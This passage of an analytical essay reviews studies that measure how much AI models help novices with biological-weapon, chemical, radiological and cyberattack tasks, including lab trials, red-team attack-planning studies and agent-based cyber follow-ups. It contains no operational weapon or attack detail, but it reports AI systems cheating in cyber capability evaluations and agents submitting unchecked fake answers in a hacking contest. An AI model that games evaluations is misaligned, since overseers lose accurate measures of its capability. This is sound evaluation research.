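Rare successes are even harder to detect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests starting with at least 100 people in the AI group if about 1% are likely to succeed. A group of 100 still has only a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and raising that to 95% takes about 300 people. The paper suggests that a consortium could run such large experiments, which seems more realistic than expecting each developer to recruit hundreds of people for every release.

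Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to past studies, so that developers would need a human trial only for spot checks or when the prediction was worrying. This could work eventually, but past uplift studies are few and used very different tasks and control groups, so they are a poor basis for such a formula today.

Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend three conditions, but theirs are people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition needs no participants, so researchers can easily add it to a trial with the three groups above. Including it shows whether people contribute anything themselves or just pass on the model's answers.

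The group using public AI and the group using the new model should differ only in the model. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed while preparing a study that a public model refused more requests after an update. If the public models refuse requests and the new model runs without safeguards, some of the new model's apparent advantage comes from its lack of refusals. Researchers should keep model versions fixed throughout the trial and give both groups the same level of safeguards.

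### What the trial should report

One interviewee complained that developers' reports often don't say whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. For a three-group trial, researchers should also publish the number of people and successes in each group, with a confidence interval for each of the three differences between groups. Readers can then calculate the ratios and use whichever baseline suits the decision. Readers also need to know exactly what the no-AI group could use, including its search engine settings, and which model versions the other groups had.

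Researchers should report AI use in the control group separately, including how they looked for it, how many participants they caught, how many admitted it, and the uplift before and after correcting for it. They should also describe how much participants had used AI before the trial, and compare heavy and light users within the no-AI group for signs of lost skill.

Researchers should count the people who lost interest on hearing that they might have to work without AI, as well as those who left each group later. People who never took part are the easiest to leave out. METR learned about the missing tasks because it asked its developers. Without their answers, its data would have shown a small speed-up and no obvious sign of a problem.

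## Evidence from biology uplift studies

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In most biology uplift studies, participants produce a written answer or a plan. Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of AI help with real laboratory work over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, for Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so these "novices" were new to the laboratory but not always to the subject.

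The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The 76 controls had search engines, YouTube, databases and textbooks, and could read online forums but not post in them. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search results. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, so even the controls knew more about chatbots than people did in 2021.

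The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five controls (6.6%). One more success with AI would have made the rates almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

The tasks proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of AI users would finish. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. Their forecasts were 12% for controls and 27% for AI users. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only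 about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Results on the individual tasks were slightly more favorable to AI. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI users succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model. The model estimated a 1.42-fold uplift for a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 86% probability that AI helped at all.

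Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably no large effect, which is fair if "large" means threefold. But the interval includes both no effect and a doubling of people's success rate. A developer that had promised stronger safeguards for any model that doubles the success rate couldn't tell from this trial whether the promise applied.

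The choice of baseline changes what Active Site's trial shows. The control group is a reasonable stand-in for a fixed-year baseline, apart from the AI training and any AI-written pages on the web by 2025. Under a current-tools baseline, a model released today would have to be compared with the AI group, since the public can now use models at least as good as that group's. Detecting a doubling from 5.2% to 10.4% would take about 410 people per group, more than five times as many as the trial had.

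Nine of the 153 novices (5.9%) completed the core tasks, and most of the nine had no AI. The control group would therefore have exceeded an absolute threshold of 5% of novices without AI. However, this figure overstates what novices could do alone, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants attempt each task separately.

### Poor advice or poor technique

The result should hold for some time if the novices mainly lacked manual skill, since a better chatbot can't do the lab work for them, but it may already be out of date if the main problem was bad advice from the 2025 models.

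Some of the evidence suggests that manual skill limited participants' success. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think AI had helped them less, while the controls increasingly believed it would have helped them. However, more than half of the controls succeeded at cell culture without AI, even though it depends heavily on technique.

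Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND. They looked closely at DNA assembly, where participants first had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a list and the right method for joining them. A chatbot should be most useful for that choice, because making it requires only a computer.

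In the original count, 60 AI users requested materials and 56 of them asked for the correct ones, but only 12 made the correct product. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, with the right ones among them, which made failures of technique look more common than they were. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That success rate of 41% is about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

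Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. They think a new trial could find more uplift.

As a rough estimate, if a newer model had led all 60 people to a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 AI users (32%) would have finished this task instead of 12 (16%). The controls did at least as well at this task as the AI group, so the uplift would have been about twofold at most. Even that is probably too high, because the 29 people who found a workable plan may also have been better at lab work, and a novice may not follow good advice. Still, it would be a mistake to cite the 2025 trial as evidence that current models give novices little help.

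### Larger gains on written questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift with models from about the same period. The study, by SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, took place entirely on computers and had 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people without scientific training answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single coding or design task, with or without AI, and had up to 13 hours if it was one of the longest tasks.

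The controls could search the web, but had to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid AI summaries. The study platform recorded all use of its own models, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out that controls used AI elsewhere. They thought this was unlikely because most of the people answering written questions were hourly staff who worked in person and got no bonus for good results.

Average accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio, which compares each group's chance of being right with its chance of being wrong:

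odds ratio = [*p₁* / (1 − *p₁*)] / [*p₀* / (1 − *p₀*)].

If *p₀* is 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 makes *p₁* about 18%, which is about a 3.6-fold rise in accuracy. The difference between the odds ratio and the rise in accuracy would be larger on easier questions. Scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on one virology test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about human pathogens.

Only one of the eight sets of tasks showed no benefit from AI. On a long virology design problem, the controls scored 58.2% and the AI users 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key published paper for that problem, and they suspect this removed the need to search for it. If so, much of AI's advantage elsewhere came from finding information quickly. The evidence is weak because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

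The study measured the effect of publicly available AI models. Its results can be used to compare those models with the tools of 2021, but not to estimate the marginal risk of a new model. If the control group had been allowed to use the same models, the expected uplift would have been zero.

The AI group's scores understate the current-tools baseline. On most of the tests with comparable data, the best model alone did better than the novices who had AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, models alone scored 60.5%, while novices with AI scored 42.2%. Someone who copied the model's answers would have beaten the average participant. As people learn to use AI better, the current-tools baseline will rise even if nobody releases another model.

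### Why a computer study can find more uplift

At a starting accuracy of 5%, the interval Zhang and colleagues report corresponds to roughly a 2.4- to 5.3-fold rise. It barely overlaps with the laboratory trial's pooled interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Both results could still be right, because they measure different kinds of success.

One reason is that Hong and colleagues gave their participants 156 hours over eight weeks, twelve times as long as anyone in the computer study spent on a task. AI saves people a lot of searching, but people with eight weeks can do much of it themselves. Suppose AI raises the share of novices who find a workable plan from 5% to 17% after a day, and from 60% to 75% after eight weeks. The uplift would be 3.4-fold after a day and 1.25-fold after eight weeks.

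Physical work makes any uplift harder to detect. If only one in ten people with a workable plan can carry it out, the one-day success rates fall to 0.5% and 1.7%. The ratio is still 3.4, but the difference shrinks from 12 percentage points to 1.2. A trial would need nearly 1,200 people per group to detect it reliably, compared with about 100 for the plans alone. A laboratory trial can therefore find no significant difference even when AI has the same relative effect on laboratory success as on planning.

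Test questions also leave the novice less to do, because an expert has already written them in the right terms and included the relevant facts. At the bench, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them to the model. Many participants in the laboratory trial may not have done this well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

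For a threshold about enabling novices to make a weapon, the laboratory trial tests something closer to the danger than tasks on a computer do. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) says the trial was run because models were outscoring virology experts on troubleshooting questions, but it was unclear whether a novice could use them to do the laboratory work. But nine successes in total are weak evidence, and developers shouldn't ignore the larger gains on computer tasks because of them.

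### Amazon's study of attack plans

Studies based on written plans don't always find large uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, published in July 2026 by researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, describes a study in which 527 non-experts, whom the paper counts as "red teams", planned fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For every type of weapon except nuclear, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course, and nobody could have completed a degree in the field. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the AI model.

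The researchers divided the participants for each type of weapon into three groups. The treatment-only group wrote its plans with an unreleased model from the start. The control-only group had six hours to write a plan without the model. The crossover group planned without the model on the first day, then had four hours on the second day to revise its plans with it.

This design measures two kinds of uplift. "Generative" uplift is the model's help in writing a plan from scratch. In the biological part, it was measured by comparing 49 treatment-only plans with the 90 that the other two groups wrote without the model. "Revisionist" uplift is the model's help in improving an existing plan, measured by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

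The researchers count uplift as "material" only if the same measure improves in both comparisons. Each improvement must be statistically significant after correcting for testing many measures, and must equal at least 10% of the measure's range (for example, 10 percentage points on an estimated chance of success).

Requiring both comparisons to agree makes up for a weakness in the revisionist one. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement from four more hours of work would count as revisionist uplift. The generative comparison doesn't have this problem, because all its plans come from the first day. However, requiring agreement also makes it easier to miss a real effect. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting one, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time.

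The researchers separately tested whether plans written with the model were reliable enough to be dangerous. Specialists estimated the chance that each plan would lead to the use of a weapon. The researchers compared the average estimate with the share of known past plots in which a weapon was used. For nuclear material, they used the share of thefts in which nobody recovered the material.

| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Estimated success with the model | Past rate used as threshold |
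|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 8% | 17% |

The radiological plans also exceeded a second threshold, for mass casualties. Radiological weapons were the only type to meet all the criteria, and biological weapons showed the least uplift. Amazon updated its content filters and trained the model to resist the dangerous requests it had identified. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

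Using past plots bases an absolute threshold on real events, but it sets the lowest threshold where attackers have failed most often. The radiological figure comes from three cases out of 42, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%. The radiological plans' 23% would have been below the biological threshold. The test also uses only plans written with the model, so exceeding the threshold doesn't by itself show that the model was the cause.

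The paper doesn't make entirely clear whether the controls could use AI. It describes their tools as internet access through a "traditional search engine", which seems to exclude chatbots but leaves open whether the search engine showed AI summaries. This baseline also fits poorly with the paper's definition of material uplift, which is the gain over what people could achieve with "other publicly available research or tools". By 2026 those tools included many capable AI models. No group had a public model, so the study can't show how much of the radiological uplift, if any, would remain if the controls could also use current public AI models.

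The biological result is surprising given the large gains on test questions that Zhang and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and scoring, so the difference in results may not mean much. Better answers to separate questions also may not produce a much better plan, because a plan can fail at any step.

### An older model as the comparison

In Anthropic's earlier planning trials, participants had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. The control groups had only the internet because, Anthropic wrote, the usefulness of AI should be compared with "the most easily accessible alternative". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists the 2025 results as a 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4, with eight to ten people in each group. A chatbot is now about as easy to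 reach as a search engine, so the same reasoning supports letting the controls use AI.

Anthropic's trial for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, partly addressed this. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefence, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that was already in the scientific literature. Graders used a 96-point scale and also checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

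A control group of six people had only the internet, ten people had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 critical failures and the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3. Anthropic shows the control group's results only in a chart. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card, gives the control group's average score as 0.27 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for Mythos Preview working alone.

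The Opus 4.6 group gives the trial a current-tools baseline, because that model was already public. The internet-only group is the closest the trial comes to the 2023 baseline that Anthropic says it uses, and Mythos Preview users did significantly better than that group. They also averaged 2.3 fewer critical failures than Opus 4.6 users, a reduction of about a third. Anthropic set an absolute threshold for a notable result, an average below 1.8 failures, and neither model's users came close to it.

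All of these comparisons are imprecise. If individual results varied with a standard deviation of 2, the 95% interval for the 2.3-failure improvement would run from about 0.5 to 4.1. In an earlier trial, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, one fewer than the later group using the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. That the group with the older model did better suggests that chance or scheduling could also explain a good part of the 2.3-failure improvement.

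Refusals could also explain some of it, since Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group's model had no safeguards but doesn't say the same of Opus 4.6.

Larger groups would help, but experts are hard to recruit. Anthropic's three groups had 28 people in total, while a comment on the forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* suggests that around 100 experts would probably be enough for random assignment to even out their differences in skill.

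The average number of failures also hides how close anyone was to a protocol that would work. If each of the 18 failures were equally likely and independent, the chance of avoiding all of them with an average of 4.3 would be

(1 − 4.3/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.7%.

With an average of 6.6 failures, about 0.03% of protocols would be flawless. Mythos Preview would then have cut failures by only a third but made a flawless protocol more than twenty times as likely, though still very rare. At the pass mark of 1.8, about 15% of protocols would be flawless. The assumption is crude, since a careful participant probably avoids several mistakes at once, and nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol. But when one error is enough to fail, a modest fall in errors can greatly raise the success rate. Anthropic also notes that even a perfect protocol would be hard for experts to carry out.

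Mythos Preview did about as well without the biologists, averaging 4.0 critical failures in five runs with extra tools. The biologists seem to have added little on this task.

### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, does not include the virology protocol trial. Anthropic now assumes that a model this capable can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, unless compelling evidence shows that it can't. It therefore applies the safeguards without first measuring how much the model helps. Most of its new human studies concern novel weapons and test whether the model can replace scarce expertise.

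Anthropic asked six biologists to protect a crop from an imagined disease, a task with a beneficial purpose, and paired each with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three did not. All six pairs used Mythos 5 and had 16 hours. Two of the three non-specialist pairs outperformed every specialist pair, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

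Six teams are too few to show this. If the ranking were random, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five. Every team also had AI, so the exercise can't show whether the specialists would have won without it.

Anthropic asked the graders to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. Their estimates ranged from 40 to 95 working days and averaged 72.5. At eight hours a day, that average is 580 hours, or about 36 times as long as the teams had. If the graders were picturing one person working alone, the ratio per person is half that, because each team had two people. Asking for estimates avoids having to find people who will work without AI, but it replaces a measured baseline with a guess.

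A chemistry study still included a no-AI control group. Seven chemists with doctorates used Mythos 5 to plan a novel chemical agent, while three others had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but three people are too few to show how well chemists do without AI. In a separate biological exercise, all five teams had the model, and none produced a plan without critical gaps.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It still restricted access to the model's most advanced biological abilities. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which covers the next version, describes the same focus on whether the model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work.

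This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, because a trial that confirmed what Anthropic already assumes about novices wouldn't change that decision. But a government that wanted to know how much more AI helps novices now than in 2025 would need someone to keep running trials like Active Site's, and a developer that has already turned on its safeguards has little reason to pay for more trials.

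## Evidence from cyberattack uplift studies

The novices in Active Site's laboratory had to do the physical work themselves, however good the chatbot's advice was. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so an AI model that can operate a computer could carry out the whole attack. RAND has used the same challenges to test first people who could ask chatbots for help and then AI agents working almost alone.

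### People with chatbots

The AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND's trial to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. They had eight hours for challenges that included three simulated attacks, each a series of questions leading from the first steps to a completed attack. Half could use leading AI models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

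Almost no participants completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. RAND says its uplift estimates for completed attacks were generally not statistically significant.

A rough calculation suggests that a trial of this size can establish little. If 38% of 39 novices with AI finished, compared with 20% of 39 without it, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point uplift would run from about −2 to 38 points. A trial would need about 96 novices per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that uplift. Detecting the 5-point uplift among technical participants, say from 40% to 45%, would take about 1,500 people per group. The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is even weaker. With 39 people in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval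 for the 13-point difference between the two uplifts would run from about −16 to 42 points.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and thinks AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. If that is right, AI could increase both the number of people who attempt attacks and the share who succeed. A trial can't measure the increase in attempts, because the researchers recruit every participant to make one.

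Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Leaving out people who failed could understate the speed-up. If AI enabled some slow people to finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would count only in the AI group.

Safeguards also limited what the AI group could do. Half of its members met refusals, and 40% of those members had to follow up at least three times. RAND therefore measured the help that people could get from chatbots with safeguards, which is less than the models were capable of giving. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, the models' safety filters were off.

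RAND doesn't explain in its summary how it kept the control group from using AI, but only widespread cheating would have changed the results much. If a tenth of the novices in the control group had secretly used AI and done as well as the AI group, the true uplift on the easiest attack would have been 20 points instead of the measured 18.

Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, found a clearer effect by counting steps instead of completed attacks. A "script kiddie" is an unskilled, opportunistic attacker. The study's 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with code written by mid-2025 models and others with only the internet. People with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which combined separate estimates for each task, found a 59% chance that a person with the code would get further than a person without it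 (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no effect.

Weaker participants again seemed to gain more. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that gain may be chance, since people selected for low scores tend to do better the next time anyway.

Both studies compare people using AI with people not using it, so they fit a fixed-year baseline, except for whatever the control groups had already learned from chatbots. Against that baseline, the mid-2025 chatbots gave novices some help with the early steps, but neither study shows that the chatbots enabled many people to complete an attack.

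### Agents working almost alone

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) revisited RAND's challenges using Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands and carry out long tasks on a computer. With the publicly available models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and otherwise did little except deal with processes that had hung.

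No novices took part in this follow-up. The claim that such attacks are now "within reach of novices" is a good inference from how little the researchers had to do, although Sperisen and colleagues note that some people may still find installing and running Claude Code daunting. The follow-up also changed both the models and the way people used them. Technical participants with chatbots had to understand each suggestion, carry it out and report the result. An agent does this itself, so some of the improvement may have come from removing the person from these steps.

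One result may also be too favourable, because the model didn't start from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues saw it use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. They treat this as a warning about half-repaired systems. Testers need to read the logs as well as the scores. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

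Even with these reservations, the follow-up shows that the trial is not a reliable guide to present danger. RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, but agents available in April could already do everything its participants couldn't. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, task length would have quadrupled in the roughly nine and a half months between the August 2025 models and the trial's publication. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin.

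Results change especially abruptly when attacks have many steps. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a failure at any of them ends it. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the attack in 3% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. A trial that records only completed attacks would show almost no success at first and near-certain success soon after. Counting completed steps, as Che and colleagues did, gives earlier warning.

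### What the people still add

When an agent succeeds every time, uplift is 100% minus the control group's success rate. On RAND's harder attacks, that is close to 100 percentage points if the control group has no AI. If the control group has the public agents, no new model can show any uplift, however capable it is, because those agents already succeed every time. An absolute threshold, based on whether agents can complete the attacks, is most useful here. The agents did complete them, and the test took a few hours and cost $20.

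RAND's human results are still useful because they show that the challenges were hard. Almost all the technical people given eight hours and a chatbot failed the harder attacks, so an agent's success on those attacks means more than success on a test that any beginner could pass. Without these results, readers would have to rely on the test designers' own judgment of the difficulty.

A human comparison can also show whether the person using AI contributes anything. Tang (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, reports that agents that directed their own prompting and tool use came second overall, ahead of most human teams. A trial of people using such agents could understate what the agents can do alone.

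The finding about public agents supports using a current-tools baseline when deciding whether to release another model with similar abilities. However, Anthropic can still refuse requests and close accounts, which it couldn't do if attackers ran the model themselves. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Effective safeguards on a closed model therefore seem to give defenders roughly half a year before open models catch up with it, and a developer who assumes every attacker already has that model gives up this delay too early.

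### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Most cyber tests have no control group. They use people to measure how hard each task is, usually by timing them. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. For example, if a model solves half of the tasks that take specialists three hours, its 50% time horizon is three hours.

Hacking competitions are a convenient source of data on how long humans take to solve security tasks. In a "capture the flag" competition, teams solve security puzzles and submit a hidden piece of text as proof. *Cybench* (2024) took 40 professional-level tasks from four such competitions and measured their difficulty by first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. These times are objective and were recorded under pressure, but they reflect the best result among many teams rather than the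 performance of a typical expert. The first solve also tends to come sooner when more teams enter, even though the task is no easier.

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used the *Cybench* times as the main anchor for estimating other human times. It estimated that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of 6 minutes. Peters later agreed with a reader that the competition times weren't very comparable with other human times, and that this could be a large part of why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software engineering. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), Peters also acknowledged having relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times, and planned to pay a security expert instead.

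The successor study, by Lyptus Research, used 291 tasks with times calibrated by ten professionals. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports a 50% time horizon of about three hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Growth at that rate explains only part of the difference between the two studies, because nine months of growth would have raised the time horizon from 6 minutes to about 18. The remaining tenfold difference presumably came from changes in method, including the tasks, the number of attempts and the human times.

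A model's time horizon also depends on its token budget. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers let it process ten million tokens per task instead of two million. A time horizon is therefore hard to interpret unless the token budget and the source of the human times are reported with it.

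AISI has timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its main set and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It considers timings more objective than other measures of difficulty, but they are expensive for the longest tasks, where they matter most. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and AISI has few human timings for these six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Measuring a longer time horizon would mean paying specialists to spend several days on a single task.

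### Six years of student competitions

AI use by the people being timed can make both kinds of measurement unreliable. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 2021 to 2026 records of picoCTF, a large hacking competition for students and independent learners run by Carnegie Mellon University. The median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. The mean fell from 309 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2026.

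The change wasn't limited to the fastest team on each problem. The share of the field that solved a typical hard challenge rose from 5–7% to over 18%. Nearly half of active first-time entrants solved at least one, compared with 20–26% in most earlier years. At the top, the competition stopped separating teams by score:

| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place |
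|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

Kearns and colleagues couldn't see which tools people used, so they inferred the cause of the change in 2026. They argue that the challenges were no easier than before, and that leaked answers would have produced later bursts of solves among weaker teams instead of fast solves at the start. There is also some direct evidence of AI use. Several participants contacted the organisers, some to contest a disqualification, because their agents had found fake answers online and submitted them without checking. AI is by far the most plausible explanation for the change.

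The results for returning competitors are harder to interpret. Among the 800 people whose second competition came before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of the 3,824 whose second competition came after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suggest that people who relied on AI may have developed less skill.

But a percentile rank depends on how everyone else performs. Someone who solves twice as many challenges as last year will still drop in the rankings if most of the field solves three times as many. The earlier group also consisted entirely of people who competed in both 2021 and 2022, and picoCTF had an expanded track for beginners in 2022. An influx of beginners could have pushed returning competitors up the rankings. The later group is probably less specialised too, as Kearns and colleagues point out. The 43-point gap is therefore weak evidence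 that AI makes people worse at hacking. The sharp fall in solve times does strongly indicate that competition results no longer measure what people can do without AI.

According to Anthropic's *Cyber competitions*, the company enters Claude in contests such as picoCTF to test its abilities. Claude's rank in a 2026 contest would depend partly on how many of its opponents used AI, perhaps Claude itself.

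### How AI-assisted times shrink a model's score

Suppose a model solves half of a set of 2025 tasks, each of which took the first team to solve it 40 minutes. Based on first-solve times, the model's 50% horizon is 40 minutes. Testers then replace the set with equally hard tasks from 2026, which AI-assisted teams first solved in 5 minutes. The model again solves half, so its horizon falls to 5 minutes even though its capability has not changed. If the developer had promised stronger safeguards at a horizon of 30 minutes, the model would have crossed that threshold on the 2025 tasks but not on the 2026 tasks.

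The same error can make progress look slower than it is. If models' true horizons double every 5 months while AI help doubles the speed of the people being timed every 10 months, the measured horizon doubles only every 10 months. After 20 months, the true horizon is 16 times as long, but the measured horizon is only 4 times as long. In the extreme case, the specialist starts an agent and waits for it to finish, so the time recorded as human is the agent's.

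These findings favour a fixed-year human baseline. Testers could keep using times recorded before 2023, but solutions to old competition tasks are often online, and a model may have learned them in training. New tasks avoid that problem, but the human times recorded for them are AI-assisted. Paying specialists to solve new, unpublished tasks under supervision and without AI would avoid both problems, at least while enough specialists are still used to working without AI.

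### Where cyber differs from biology

AI use is common enough in security that companies running competitions now plan for it. Kearns and colleagues report that some platforms let organisers allow or forbid AI. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, from the training company Hack The Box, describes the company's contest for corporate security teams and its separate benchmark comparing AI-augmented teams with human-only ones. A control group without AI therefore probably represents today's professionals less well in cybersecurity than in laboratory work, much of which is still manual.

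How much those professionals gain is less certain. In the competition described by Help Net Security, 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams and 46% of 958 human-only teams solved at least one challenge. The AI-assisted teams solved 3.2 times as many challenges overall but only 1.69 times as many among the top 5%, and the best human-only team beat the best AI-assisted one. The teams were not randomly assigned, but the pattern is similar to RAND's, with the largest gains among weaker participants.

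Cyber tests also resemble the real threat more closely than biology trials do. A tester can let an agent attempt a complete attack on a simulated network, as AISI did with Zero Energy, whereas a biology trial has to use harmless stand-ins for parts of the process. Cyber tests are also easier to repeat. RAND's researchers could rerun their challenges within months, while repeating a trial like Active Site's would take another eight weeks in a laboratory. These differences make absolute thresholds much more practical for cyberattacks than for helping novices make biological weapons.

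Defenders' use of AI complicates all of these comparisons. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* describes a pilot in which British government departments used frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Human experts checked the findings, and the departments fixed all the critical vulnerabilities. If AI doubles the share of vulnerable systems that a novice can break into, from 10% to 20%, but defenders' use of AI halves the number of vulnerable systems, the number of successful attacks stays the same. An uplift trial on an unchanging target would still measure a doubling in the novice's success rate.

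That supports judging present danger by current defences as well as attackers' current tools. Sperisen and colleagues want future evaluations to include people who actively defend the target, and AISI is adding active defences to its simulated networks. Results will then depend on the defenders' skill and whether they also have AI, so testers will have to choose a baseline for defenders too.

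## What expert level means when experts use AI

Cyber tests compare models with experts' completion times, and biology tests compare them with experts' scores. Developers then report that a model has reached "expert level", which doesn't distinguish between three questions: whether the model beats an expert working without AI, whether it beats an expert who uses AI, and whether it makes experts more dangerous. Answering one doesn't answer the others. A model could outscore every unaided virologist and still add little to what a skilled attacker can do, while a model that scored below the virologists might save them months of reading.

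### How virologists scored 22%

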